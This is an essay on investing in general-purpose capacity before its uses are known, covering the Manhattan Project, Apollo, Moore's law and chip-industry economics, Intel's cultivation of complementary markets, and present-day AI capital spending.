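# Investing in general capacity before its uses are known: the semiconductor race, other precedents and AI

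## Projects with a fixed goal and investment in general capacity

Some investment buys a general capability before many of its uses are known. A railway company lays track before it knows what traffic will come. A chip maker learns to fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's work, onto the same piece of silicon, and other firms then work out what to do with them. Electric power, optical fibre and the Space Shuttle also involved this kind of investment, with very different results. The newest case is artificial intelligence (AI). *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for AI-related capital expenditure in 2026. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as track, factories, cables and data centres.

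One reason to expect valuable uses from a capability of this sort is that people will find things to do with something general if it is cheap enough. Another is that people found uses for railways and computers that the builders never planned. Both reasons have some merit, but neither guarantees that valuable uses will follow. Even an investor who is right that uses will come can lose everything if the uses come too late or somebody else collects the money.

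### Programmes with a finish line

A fixed-goal programme is a large project that succeeds when it achieves one stated result. The usual American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares both with the energy research that the federal government funded after the 1973 oil embargo.

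| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Federal energy R&D, 1974–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Fiscal years | 5 | 14 | 35 |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of US GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The bomb cost $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, about fifteen times the first estimate of $148 million. The figures in the Apollo column are too low. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) checked NASA's yearly budget submissions and found that the data set behind the column omits nearly $1 billion of direct costs and all indirect costs, such as space centres and salaries. Dreier's total is $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, compared with the $19.4 billion used by the Congressional Research Service. It is within 2 per cent of the figure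 NASA gave Congress in 1973. If the missing costs fell in the same years as the rest, Apollo's peak was nearer half a per cent of GDP.

Both projects had a single customer, the government, and a test of success that anyone could apply. The bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. The crew of Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969 and returned home. NASA had also given Apollo broader aims with no natural end, including scientific exploration and American pre-eminence in space, but spending was tied to the landing. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the peak of spending in 1966, three years before the first landing. NASA's budget proposal of 1973 stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no further funding.

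The Manhattan Project rose and fell faster. It had about 125,000 people at work at its height in 1944, and the number dropped steeply from September 1945, once the war was over. (The Congressional Research Service dates peak funding to 1946; Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the year of highest spending, which fits the employment figures better.)

A capacity programme has no such finish. It is sustained investment in a general capability, measured by a quantity such as transistors, bandwidth or kilowatts, without a fixed final use. The number of components on a chip, for example, rose for decades under Moore's law, Gordon Moore's projection that it would double at a regular interval, and there is always another doubling to fund. Engineers can measure exactly how much capacity they have added, but this doesn't show whether anyone needed it.

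The two kinds of programme overlap more than their definitions suggest. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) found that about 73 per cent of the project's money went on plant and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. The project therefore built an industry, which the Atomic Energy Commission took over once the project ended, but that industry had a single product, which its owners had chosen before construction began. The energy research in the right-hand column of the table falls between the two kinds. Its managers wanted energy sources that were diverse, clean and commercially viable, aims that sometimes conflict, and private buyers had to want the result.

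Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested the argument, often made by admirers of Apollo, that a project with a fixed goal also produces general benefits. They used the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union in space technology to isolate research money that reached contractors as a windfall, then tracked its effects on manufacturing. Value added, employment and capital grew in space-related sectors. The wider economic effects were modest, and Florida State University (2026), in its summary of the work, reports few signs of broader technological spillovers. A study of manufacturing could miss gains elsewhere, such as in weather forecasting. Still, the findings count against the idea that any large technical effort will repay its cost through unplanned uses.

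### Three kinds of ignorance

People who argue about whether a big investment will pay off are often unsure about different things. They may not know whether engineers can build the product, whether enough customers will buy it for a purpose that is already understood, or what it will be used for.

Throughout the Manhattan Project, it was clear what an atomic bomb was for and who would receive it, but the project was a gamble on feasibility. According to the US Department of Energy's official history, it was an open question at the start of 1943 whether the project could produce bombs in time to affect the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, funded three unproven ways of making bomb fuel at once and skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers would normally build first. The first electromagnetic separation unit at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had leaking vacuum tanks and failed welds, and Groves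 shut it down in December 1943 after rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted out its magnets. By mid-1944 spending had reached $100 million a month, and the narrative history *The Manhattan Project* describes success in time for the war as still not assured.

Synthetic fuel had a familiar use, since drivers were already buying petrol, but demand was still a problem. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large plants that private industry would not finance by itself. Then oil prices fell, and a plant that makes sense when oil is expensive can be worthless when it is cheap, even if it runs well. The corporation closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service lists cheaper energy among the causes, along with environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

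Not knowing the uses themselves is harder to imagine, because we now know what they turned out to be. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford University, collected examples of technologies whose uses were not foreseen. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for research on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell, the American telephone company, at first refused to patent it on the grounds that light waves had never mattered to communications. Lasers now carry telephone traffic through glass fibre. In a 1994 talk reported in Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, Rosenberg also discussed the telephone, radio, the computer, the steam engine and the video recorder, and said the future had been "obviously not obvious" to the people who saw such things arrive. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* gives two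 of Rosenberg's reasons: new technologies usually appear in a primitive state, and their success may depend on other inventions that do not exist yet.

Each kind of ignorance calls for different evidence. Builders can test feasibility with experiments and prototypes, and they can estimate demand from orders, surveys and price forecasts, though prices can change. Almost the only evidence about unknown uses is what happens when many people get cheap access and try things. A chart of falling cost per transistor settles a doubt about engineering, but people regularly offer it as an answer to doubts about uses, which it doesn't address.

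Rosenberg's examples also support less than they may seem to, because the list includes only successes. They show that intelligent people on the spot failed to foresee important uses, but not how often new capabilities find such uses. Rosenberg made the narrower claim that it has been "remarkably difficult to appreciate the potential significance of an invention" when it first appears. DBx (2024), in *Quotation of the Day*, a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, takes that passage as a warning against industrial policy, in which governments choose which industries to support. The warning also applies to private builders, though they are at least risking their own shareholders' money.

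### General-purpose technologies and the problem of waiting

The best theoretical reason to expect uses to appear comes from *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?*, a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. In its account, which became standard, a general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The last property matters most here. A better electric motor makes it worthwhile to redesign the machine tool it drives, and better machine tools give the motor's maker a reason to improve the motor again.

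Economists call a product, skill or way of working a complement if it makes another product more useful, as software does for a processor. Complements also create a difficulty, because they usually belong to someone else.

In a hypothetical example, a chip maker can spend 10 on a faster chip, and a software firm can spend 10 on a program that needs it. Customers would pay 30 for the pair and nothing for either alone. If the firms split the 30 equally, each makes 5 when both invest and loses 10 when it invests alone. A firm that doubts the other will invest therefore holds back, and both can go on waiting even though investing together would earn them a joint profit of 10. Trust is not always enough to solve this problem. If competition leaves the chip maker with only 8 of the 30, it will refuse to spend 10 even when the program is already on sale.

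Having many user industries makes a technology more valuable, but it also creates another way for the benefits to reach firms that didn't pay for them. Each industry that adopts a chip enlarges the market for the next chip, which helps every other industry, but no industry counts that benefit when it sets its own budget. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that makers and users, left to themselves, will tend to innovate too little and too late. Three things can overcome this problem: a large customer that commits in advance, a maker that pays for some of the complements itself, or a dependable timetable of improvement, which lets a software firm write for the chip it expects in two years.

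The theory also predicts disappointing early results. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, from *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology prompts investment in complements and affects the economy only after enough of them exist. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first, and growth picks up later. Wang and Chen, who consider AI a plausible general-purpose technology, similarly observe that complementary investment comes before anyone can verify the social return in productivity data.

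Poor returns in the first years make a programme hard to judge midway, because Helpman and Trajtenberg's model predicts them for a technology that will transform the economy, and a failing technology produces them too. Economists apply the label "general-purpose technology" most confidently in retrospect. Applied early, the label is a forecast, and a builder who uses it to explain away weak demand is assuming that the technology will transform the economy, which is the point in dispute.

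### Price, time and who keeps the gain

Whether lower prices for capacity raise revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1 per cent fall in price. If the price of bandwidth drops by 10 per cent and customers buy 20 per cent more, the elasticity is about 2 and revenue rises by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If they buy only 5 per cent more, revenue falls.

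The difference becomes very large over a long decline in price. With a constant elasticity ε, revenue changes in proportion to p^(1−ε), where p is the price. If the price falls to a hundredth of its starting level, revenue grows tenfold at an elasticity of 1.5 and shrinks to a tenth at 0.5. Familiar uses tend to saturate, since an office needs only so many payroll runs. An industry whose price keeps falling therefore needs new uses to keep its elasticity above one.

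An asset's useful life is the number of years it can earn money before it wears out or becomes obsolete. A railway cutting can still be useful if its traffic takes thirty years to arrive, but a computer server would be worn out or obsolete by then. A $100 asset that lasts fifty years has to earn $2 a year to recover its cost, before any interest, while one that lasts five years has to earn $20. Wang and Chen count uncertainty about useful life among the risks that data-centre developers face.

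The private return is what investors earn, while the social return is what the whole economy gains, including the benefit to users who pay less than the service is worth to them. A traveller who would have paid $50 for a $10 ticket, for example, gets $40 of benefit that never reaches the railway's shareholders. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that producers captured a minuscule fraction of the gains from innovation in American business between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the producers' share as about 2.2 per cent. Innovators keep roughly 7 per cent at first, but that advantage erodes.

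The figure of around 2 per cent is an average from a model of the whole economy, and a firm that controls a bottleneck can keep a far larger share. But Nordhaus also worked an example that shows how far investors' expectations can depart from the average. He supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy" of the late 1990s had suddenly tripled, from 5 to 15 per cent a year, and that its entrepreneurs could keep 90 per cent of the gain. On plausible assumptions, their companies would have become worth $6 trillion more, which is close to what the stock market added to the value of such companies between 1995 and 2000. Shareholders were paying prices that fitted a 90 per cent share, far above the usual one.

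Railways, chips, fibre, power stations, the Shuttle and data centres are too unlike one another for a single scorecard. The same five questions apply to all of them, though:

1. What did the builders expect, going by what they said or wrote at the time?
2. What did they build, how much of it, and how long would it last?
3. Which uses came, and when, compared with the life of the assets?
4. Who created those uses: the builders, their customers, or people the builders had never heard of?
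5. Who gained, and did the people who put up the money get it back?

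## The race to put more transistors on a chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components and the wiring between them. Most of the components are transistors, with some resistors, diodes and capacitors. Before Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working chip in 1958, engineers bought components singly and wired them together. Chip makers have since paid to double the number of components on a chip again and again, and the original argument for doing so was about manufacturing cost.

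### Why one size of chip is cheapest

Gordon Moore made the argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a four-page article in a trade magazine. He was then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker.

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into chips and puts each good chip in a package. The package costs about the same whether the chip has five components or fifty, so adding components lowers the packaging cost per component. But flaws occur at random on the wafer, one flaw can ruin a whole chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. The cost per component is therefore lowest at an intermediate chip size, beyond which the added waste outweighs the further saving on packaging.

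Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that

cost per component = (F + cA·e^(DA)) / (dA)

where A is the chip's area in square millimetres, F is $1 for the package, c is $0.05 for each square millimetre of processed silicon, d is 10 components per square millimetre, and D is the average number of defects per square millimetre. If defects fall at random, a fraction e^(−DA) of the chips escape them. The factory must therefore process e^(DA) chips to get a good one, which is why that term multiplies the cost of the silicon.

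| Components on the chip | Good chips, D = 0.02 | Cost per component, D = 0.02 | Good chips, D = 0.01 | Cost per component, D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 2.55¢ | 95% | 2.53¢ |
| 100 | 82% | 1.61¢ | 90% | 1.55¢ |
| 250 | 61% | 1.22¢ | 78% | 1.04¢ |
| 370 | 48% | 1.32¢ | 69% | 0.99¢ |
| 500 | 37% | 1.56¢ | 61% | 1.02¢ |
| 1,000 | 14% | 3.79¢ | 37% | 1.46¢ |

At the higher defect rate, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 250 components. If the factory halves its defects, that number rises to about 370, and the lowest cost per component falls by a fifth. A 50-component chip hardly gets cheaper, so a cleaner factory is worth paying for only if customers will buy bigger chips. Finer printing helps even more. If engineers double d, the chip with the lowest cost per component keeps the same area but holds twice as many components at half the cost each.

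In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make. On those figures, the 1970 chip would hold twenty times as many components and cost twice as much. The number of components that minimized the cost of each had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore extended the trend to 65,000 in 1975.

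Moore's forecast was bold given how little data he had. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, he drew the line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The earliest point was a single transistor, and doubling one component sixteen times gives 65,536. Thirty years later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, a talk to chip-printing engineers, Moore (1995) admitted that he had not expected much precision and had mainly wanted to persuade people that chips had a future.

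In the 1965 article, Moore was confident that chips with many more components could be made. At the dimensions factories were already using, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, and he thought better yields needed no new science: "Only the engineering effort is needed." He also named uses, including home computers, automatic controls for cars, portable communications equipment and an electronic wristwatch, though he expected the most from large systems such as telephone exchanges. The list is impressive in hindsight, but he did not estimate how many people would buy any of these things, and his forecast for 1970 assumed that factories could make the larger circuits "in moderate quantities". He showed that bigger chips would be cheaper per component if there was demand for them.

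### The government as first customer

Few private customers bought chips at first. Moore recalled in 1995 that many of the engineers who might have bought chips preferred to design their own circuits, and thought the industry's job was to supply them with transistors. They also had good reasons to avoid the early chips. The Computer History Museum's *1962*, on the first computers to use chips, describes the chips as fairly slow, able to replace only a handful of components, and many times as expensive as the separate transistors that did the same work. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the industry, reports that IBM, which was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against using chips in its new 360 series of computers.

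The US government was willing to pay. Slomovic reproduces these figures for American purchases. The government amounts for 1962 to 1964 are estimates, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Year | All chip purchases ($ million) | Government ($ million) | Government share | Everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
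| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's share fell even though its spending doubled between 1965 and 1968, because private buyers' spending grew much faster, from $22 million to $197 million.

Two decisions in 1962 moved chips into large-scale production. NASA announced that the prototype of Apollo's guidance computer would use them, and the Air Force chose them to guide its Minuteman II nuclear missile. EEJournal reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory designing the Apollo computer bought its first 100 chips from Fairchild in February 1962 at $43.50 each, and ordered 200 more in April at $29.10 each.

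Apollo's chip purchases were too small to justify giving it most of the credit for this, as people often do. That makes it a weaker example of a fixed-goal programme launching a capacity programme. According to the Computer History Museum, Apollo used 200,000 chips in total at $20 to $30 each, or $4–6 million, while the government spent about $111 million on chips from 1962 to 1965. On those figures, Apollo accounted for at most about 5 per cent of government purchases. Military projects must have paid for much more, including Minuteman, which had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user by 1965. Apollo may have mattered more as a demonstration, since Moore's 1965 article cites it as evidence that whole circuits could be as reliable as the best single transistors.

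The government helped the integrated circuit much more by buying it than by trying to invent it. During the 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for their own schemes to shrink electronics, but none of these produced the integrated circuit. Kilby worked without government money, though he knew of the government's interest. As buyers, the armed services paid high prices for the first units, made payments while work was still under way, told suppliers what went wrong, and ordered enough for factories to learn how to cut costs. They also insisted on a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between firms. Robert Noyce of Fairchild gave government research money more credit, writing in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million had grown into about $100 million of research spending. That is a supplier's estimate, and firms might have spent some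 of the money anyway.

A large early customer is one answer to the waiting problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, in which makers and users each hold back until the other invests. It worked for chips because the armed forces were at first nearly the whole market. By 1979 they and the aerospace industry bought only about 10 per cent of American semiconductors, and the Pentagon was struggling to get up-to-date chips designed for its needs. It started its own programme, which had cost nearly $1 billion by 1988. Slomovic found that only one weapons system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving the new chips by then.

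### Why the doubling slowed in 1975

Ten years after the forecast, the most complex chips were close to what Moore had predicted. Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, explained in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) where the roughly 65,000-fold improvement since 1959 had come from.

Chips had become about 20 times larger in area because factories had fewer defects. Finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these changes explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had filled the chip with working components and reduced the space used for wiring and for separating components.

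Tighter packing has a limit because a chip has only so much empty space. The best memory design of 1975, the charge-coupled device, packed its cells almost edge to edge, and Moore thought better packing could at most quadruple the number of components on a chip. Future growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

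The slowdown came immediately, as Moore's calculation had indicated. He explained in 1995 that he had predicted five more years before it because he knew Intel was developing two larger charge-coupled memories, which would have kept the industry on the old trend. Engineers then discovered that alpha particles from a chip's own packaging could wipe out stored data. Charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to these particles, so the new memories never reached the market.

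People use the term "Moore's law" loosely, which hides this history. In 1988, Slomovic still described the number of components as doubling every year. Moore joked in 1995 that the name had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

### What kept the doubling going

Historians and engineers disagree about what kind of regularity Moore's law is. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, an essay by the historian Cyrus Mody, describes two opposing views. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks the trend comes from the materials themselves, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps little to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares it to an act of Congress, in that the industry's leading institutions agreed on a pace because they needed one.

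Physics gives Kelly's argument some support. A smaller transistor is faster, uses less power and costs less, so engineers face few of the trade-offs that slow other technologies. Line widths also followed almost the same exponential trend for 35 years. But the early record shows that the market mattered too. Moore's 1975 plot has no points between 1965 and 1968, because no product of those years came close to what factories could have made. Designers had not yet worked out how to use so many components. A plot of the best chips made so far therefore measures capacity and can hide years in which much of it went unused.

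The Computer History Museum gives another common answer, that the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy because firms believed the forecast and planned by it. This explains the later decades well but the first one poorly. In a 2005 interview, Moore doubted that anybody was planning a business around the forecast in 1975.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) gives Moore a more active part. Drawing on sources that include Moore's papers at Stanford University, Lécuyer concludes that Moore designed the law as a tool to push his engineers, sell Fairchild's and later Intel's chips, and outpace rivals. The law could help sell chips because a customer who finds today's chip too expensive may still design a product around the price it will reach in two years. Lécuyer's account and Moore's recollection can both be right, since a firm can use a plot to plan and to sell long before the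 rest of the industry plans by it.

By the early 1980s belief mattered less, because a firm that fell behind lost its customers to competitors. Previously, if the few firms able to make a new chip were all late, the whole industry waited. The decisive contest was over dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. From 1976 to 1979 Japan's government and five of its electronics companies ran a joint research programme, for which the government paid about $250 million, 40 per cent of the cost. For the next product, a 64-kilobit chip, most American firms tried ambitious new techniques that would also prepare them for the generation after, and they ran into delays. Japanese firms improved the design they already had and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had about three-quarters of the world market for DRAM.

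Their success was narrower than that figure suggests. In Slomovic's data, Japan's share of world production of all chips rose from 18 per cent in 1978 to 30 per cent in 1985. The American share, including firms such as IBM that made chips for their own use, fell only from 68 to 62 per cent.

From 1992 the American industry's trade association published roadmaps that set out, years in advance, how fine the lines should be and what equipment each generation would need. An international version followed. Mody explains that firms wanted this because a chip passes through many process steps that depend on one another, with tools and materials from different suppliers. A finer printing machine is of little use until another supplier has a light-sensitive coating to match, and no supplier can see everything the others are doing. A shared target lets them all invest for the same date. The roadmaps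 gave the industry's own suppliers the kind of dependable timetable described in the previous section.

Lécuyer found that Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law and set up the roadmaps because Intel could not stay on schedule unless other companies developed the equipment. He also found that managing the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

Each account fits a different part of the history better than the whole. Physics allowed transistors to shrink, Moore's salesmanship and government orders helped start the shrinking, and competition and roadmaps kept it on a schedule. None of these guaranteed that customers would pay for the resulting chips.

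### The rising price of a factory

When Intel set up its first factory in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000. Moore said in 1995 that the figure would reach $12 million within a couple of years, for a machine that processed no more wafers per hour, although each wafer had sixteen times the area. The cost of whole factories rose too. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a November 2025 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), puts the cost of an advanced factory in the late 1960s at a few million dollars. Slomovic gives about $200 million for a memory factory in 1988. The plants under construction in 1995 would cost more than $2 billion.

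The industry calls this Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, an early member of Intel's board. The economics blog Conversable Economist states the law as follows: the cost of a factory doubles every four years. This fits the first decades fairly well but later ones badly. If a factory cost $2 billion in 1995, doubling every four years would bring the cost to more than $350 billion by 2025, but ICLE puts an advanced American factory at $10–20 billion, with some projects higher. The comparison is rough because plants differ in size, but the rise in cost has clearly slowed.

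Revenue had to grow to pay for all this, and it did, because chips had what Moore called "a fantastically elastic market". He gave no figure for the elasticity, but Slomovic's data on 1970s memory chips allow a rough estimate. Each time the total number of bits ever produced doubled, the price per bit fell to 68 per cent of its previous level. In an industry that grows at a steady rate, yearly output doubles along with the running total, so yearly revenue rises by 36 per cent (2 × 0.68 = 1.36). That corresponds to a price elasticity of about 1.8. The true figure was probably lower, because computers were spreading and people would have bought more memory even at a constant price.

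Much of the growth in American semiconductor sales came from new uses. Between 1960 and 1979 the share of sales that went into consumer products such as calculators, watches and cars rose from 5 to 28 per cent, and the share for industrial products rose from 15 to 37 per cent. The share for computers stayed at about 30 per cent. These percentages leave out chips that companies made for their own use, so they understate computers' share, but other uses clearly grew.

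Moore did not think this could last. Chip sales were about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986. At the rate they were growing, they would reach 1 per cent around 2005 and 10 per cent around 2025, but he thought much more than 1 per cent was unlikely. Capital costs were also "rising far faster than revenue". He had come to expect that money would determine the pace of progress.

### Who could afford to stay in

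An elastic market is good for an industry as a whole but can still ruin a particular firm. A chip maker has to order a factory years before it knows what demand will be. When business is good, several firms tend to order factories at once, and when those factories open, the market cannot absorb their combined output at the old price. The equipment soon goes out of date, so it loses value every month it sits idle. It therefore often makes sense for a firm to keep selling at any price that covers materials and wages, rather than shut down and wait.

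Memory makers suffered most, because one firm's memory chip can replace another's and buyers choose on price. Prices collapsed in the glut of 1985, and Intel, which had built its early business on memory, stopped making DRAM. Intel already had a reputation for entering a market early, charging high prices and leaving when competitors arrived. Slomovic found some evidence that this was a deliberate strategy and some that competition was forcing Intel out.

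Intel had been right about the technology and about demand. Customers kept buying more and more memory, but they bought it from other companies, at prices low enough that most of the benefit went to computer users. This is consistent with Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small fraction of the value they create.

Most chip companies eventually stopped owning advanced factories. They now design chips and pay a foundry, which manufactures for many designers, to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). By pooling orders from customers whose busy periods differ, a foundry can keep expensive machines running and spread research costs across those customers. ICLE argues in its paper that regulators should not mistake the resulting concentration for a lack of competition, so its praise for the arrangement may be one-sided. The paper's spending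 figures come largely from company reports and an industry factbook.

Since 2009, according to ICLE, TSMC has spent 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on capital investment, peaking above 50 per cent in 2021. Around 1980, independent chip makers typically spent 15 to 20 per cent, and Intel spent the most, at 27 per cent. But across all American semiconductor firms, research and capital spending together have stayed near 30 per cent of revenue since 2001, even as the total rose from $28 billion to $119.5 billion. The capital costs that Moore worried about fell mostly on the few companies that still build advanced factories.

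TSMC is now spending faster than ever. *TSMC's US$100 billion bet* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to $60–64 billion, about double what it spent in 2024, and forecast revenue growth of more than 40 per cent. *台積電法說》Q3美元營收估季增12% 資本支出上修至600至640億美元* (黃, 2026) gives revenue of about $40.2 billion for the second quarter and a forecast of about $45.2 billion for the third, and attributes the growth to demand for AI. If those two quarters are typical of the year, annual revenue will be about $171 billion, and capital expenditure will be 35–37 per cent of it. That share is ordinary for TSMC, but it will stay so only if revenue holds up, because TSMC cannot undo the spending if orders fall.

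### More researchers, smaller steps

Chipmakers had to pay for research as well as factories. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and wages rather than counting them, but an increase this large is hard to attribute to measurement error. It is also evidence against the idea that the trend comes from the materials and needs little from people. Transistor counts kept doubling at a steady rate because companies kept putting in more effort.

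Transistor counts have kept rising. Blackwell, an AI processor that the American chip designer Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. The most complex chip of 1975, a memory chip, had about 32,000 components, so the count doubled on average every 26 months over those 49 years, slightly slower than Moore's revised forecast. But Nvidia reached 208 billion partly by using more silicon, since Blackwell combines two very large pieces in one package.

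Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is improving much more slowly. In late 2025 TSMC began volume production of its newest generation of chips, which it calls 2-nanometre. The company says a typical chip fits about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area than the previous generation did. In Moore's 1975 analysis, finer lines alone doubled density about every three years.

A 15 per cent gain in density leaves little room for the cost per transistor to fall. In the worked example above, the silicon for each component costs c/d before any waste, where c is the cost of processing a square millimetre and d is the number of components on it. If d rises by 15 per cent, the silicon cost per component falls only if c rises by less than that. Expensive machines are pushing c up. ICLE puts the price of the most advanced chip-printing machine at more than $400 million. TSMC doesn't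 publish its wafer prices, so outsiders can only estimate whether transistors are still getting cheaper. According to ICLE, chip buyers now look for steady gains in performance per watt and per dollar, which depend on new materials, transistor designs and packaging as well as on the number of transistors.

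## How Intel looked for uses for its chips

In 1990 Gordon Moore, then the chairman of Intel, gave a talk at Stanford University on where the chip industry was going. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, quotes it at length. Moore expected the industry to make 10^16 or 10^17 transistors a year, and he asked where it would find applications for them. "Have you used your million transistors yet this year?" he said. The world had about 5.3 billion people, so even the lower figure came to nearly 2 million transistors per person a year.

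Selling a few very large computers would not be enough, so Moore wanted an application "that you can multiply by the population of the world", or at least by the number of households. His favourite candidate was speech recognition, which would let him talk to his PC and need more memory and processing than anything else he could think of. But he admitted he was "having trouble seeing the applications" that would use so much electronics.

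Moore had done better in 1965, when he named some uses in passing. The main ones all arrived within 20 years. Electronic watches with digital displays went on sale in 1972, ready-built home computers in 1977 and hand-held mobile phones in 1983–84. American carmakers put electronic engine controls into most new cars around 1980, largely to meet emissions rules, and telephone companies began installing digital exchanges in the 1970s. By 1990 these were ordinary products, and Moore needed new uses for chips.

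Speech recognition took about as long. Dictation programs for PCs appeared in the 1990s, but most people began talking to computers only after Apple put its assistant Siri on a phone in 2011, and data centres did much of Siri's processing. Someone at Stanford also asked Moore about chips for neural networks, the method behind modern speech recognition and most other AI. He said Intel had a small research group on the subject, but it was "not at all clear how big it's going to be".

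### Why Intel could not wait

Intel made the main processor in more than 80 per cent of the world's PCs. David Kirkpatrick's 1997 profile in *Fortune*, *Intel's Amazing Profit Machine*, describes how this business worked. A new processor sold for up to $1,000 at first. Intel cut the price to a little over $200 as production grew, and by then competitors were catching up, so the next processor had to be ready. Intel opened a new factory, or "fab", about every nine months, at roughly $2 billion each. Andrew Grove, the chief executive, called the fabs "fields of dreams", and Craig Barrett, the president, said Intel built them two years early, "before we have the products to run in them".

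The cycle relied on people replacing PCs that still worked. Until about 1990 Intel left it to other companies, especially Microsoft, to give them a reason to upgrade. Grove came to think this was suicidal. Microsoft could earn money by selling software for the 250 million PCs already in use, but Intel earned nothing more from a PC after it was sold. If Microsoft decided to make its programs run better on old machines, Intel's new factories would be underused. "So we have to create users and uses for our microprocessors," Grove said.

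Intel's spending on developing markets beyond its own chips rose from nothing in 1990 to more than $500 million in 1996, about 2.4 per cent of its sales, or a quarter of the cost of one factory. Kirkpatrick's other figures give a processor price of $200 and a gross margin of 60 per cent, or a gross profit of about $120 on each one. Intel could recover the $500 million by selling 4.2 million more processors, an increase of about 7 per cent on the roughly 60 million it was selling a year.

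A smaller company could not have made this calculation, because most of the extra sales would have gone to its rivals. Intel's market share therefore reduced the underinvestment that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory predicts. That share also left Intel little to gain from taking competitors' customers, so it could grow quickly only if the whole market did.

### Paying for what other companies would not build

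The first obstacle was the bus, the shared path that carries data between the parts of a PC. The existing bus was too slow for Intel's next processor, the Pentium, so customers would have paid for extra speed without noticing much of it. PC makers had always designed the bus, and Grove at first objected to Intel taking over the job, but he knew of no other design that would be fast enough. Intel developed PCI, which was about five times as fast as the previous bus. When other firms were slow to make the chips that connected PCI to the processor, Intel made those too.

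*Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2005) draws on 72 interviews with Intel managers and follows 27 projects that Intel started or considered between 1990 and 2004. Intel needed thousands of other firms to make software and accessories, but those firms had reason to fear that Intel would compete with them. Suppose a small company develops a scanner that plugs into a new Intel connection. Intel could later sell its own scanner at a price nobody else could match, or change the connection so that its own scanner worked better. A company that expects this will not develop the scanner.

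Intel tried to reassure these companies through its internal structure. Managers called raising demand for processors "Job 1" and building profitable businesses in other products "Job 2". Separate divisions with their own profit targets did Job 2, while the Intel Architecture Lab did most of Job 1. Grove set up the lab in Oregon in 1991, and by 1997 it had about 600 employees, most of them programmers. The lab was a cost centre, with a budget but no products to sell and no profit target. Grove thought this made outsiders trust its technical standards more.

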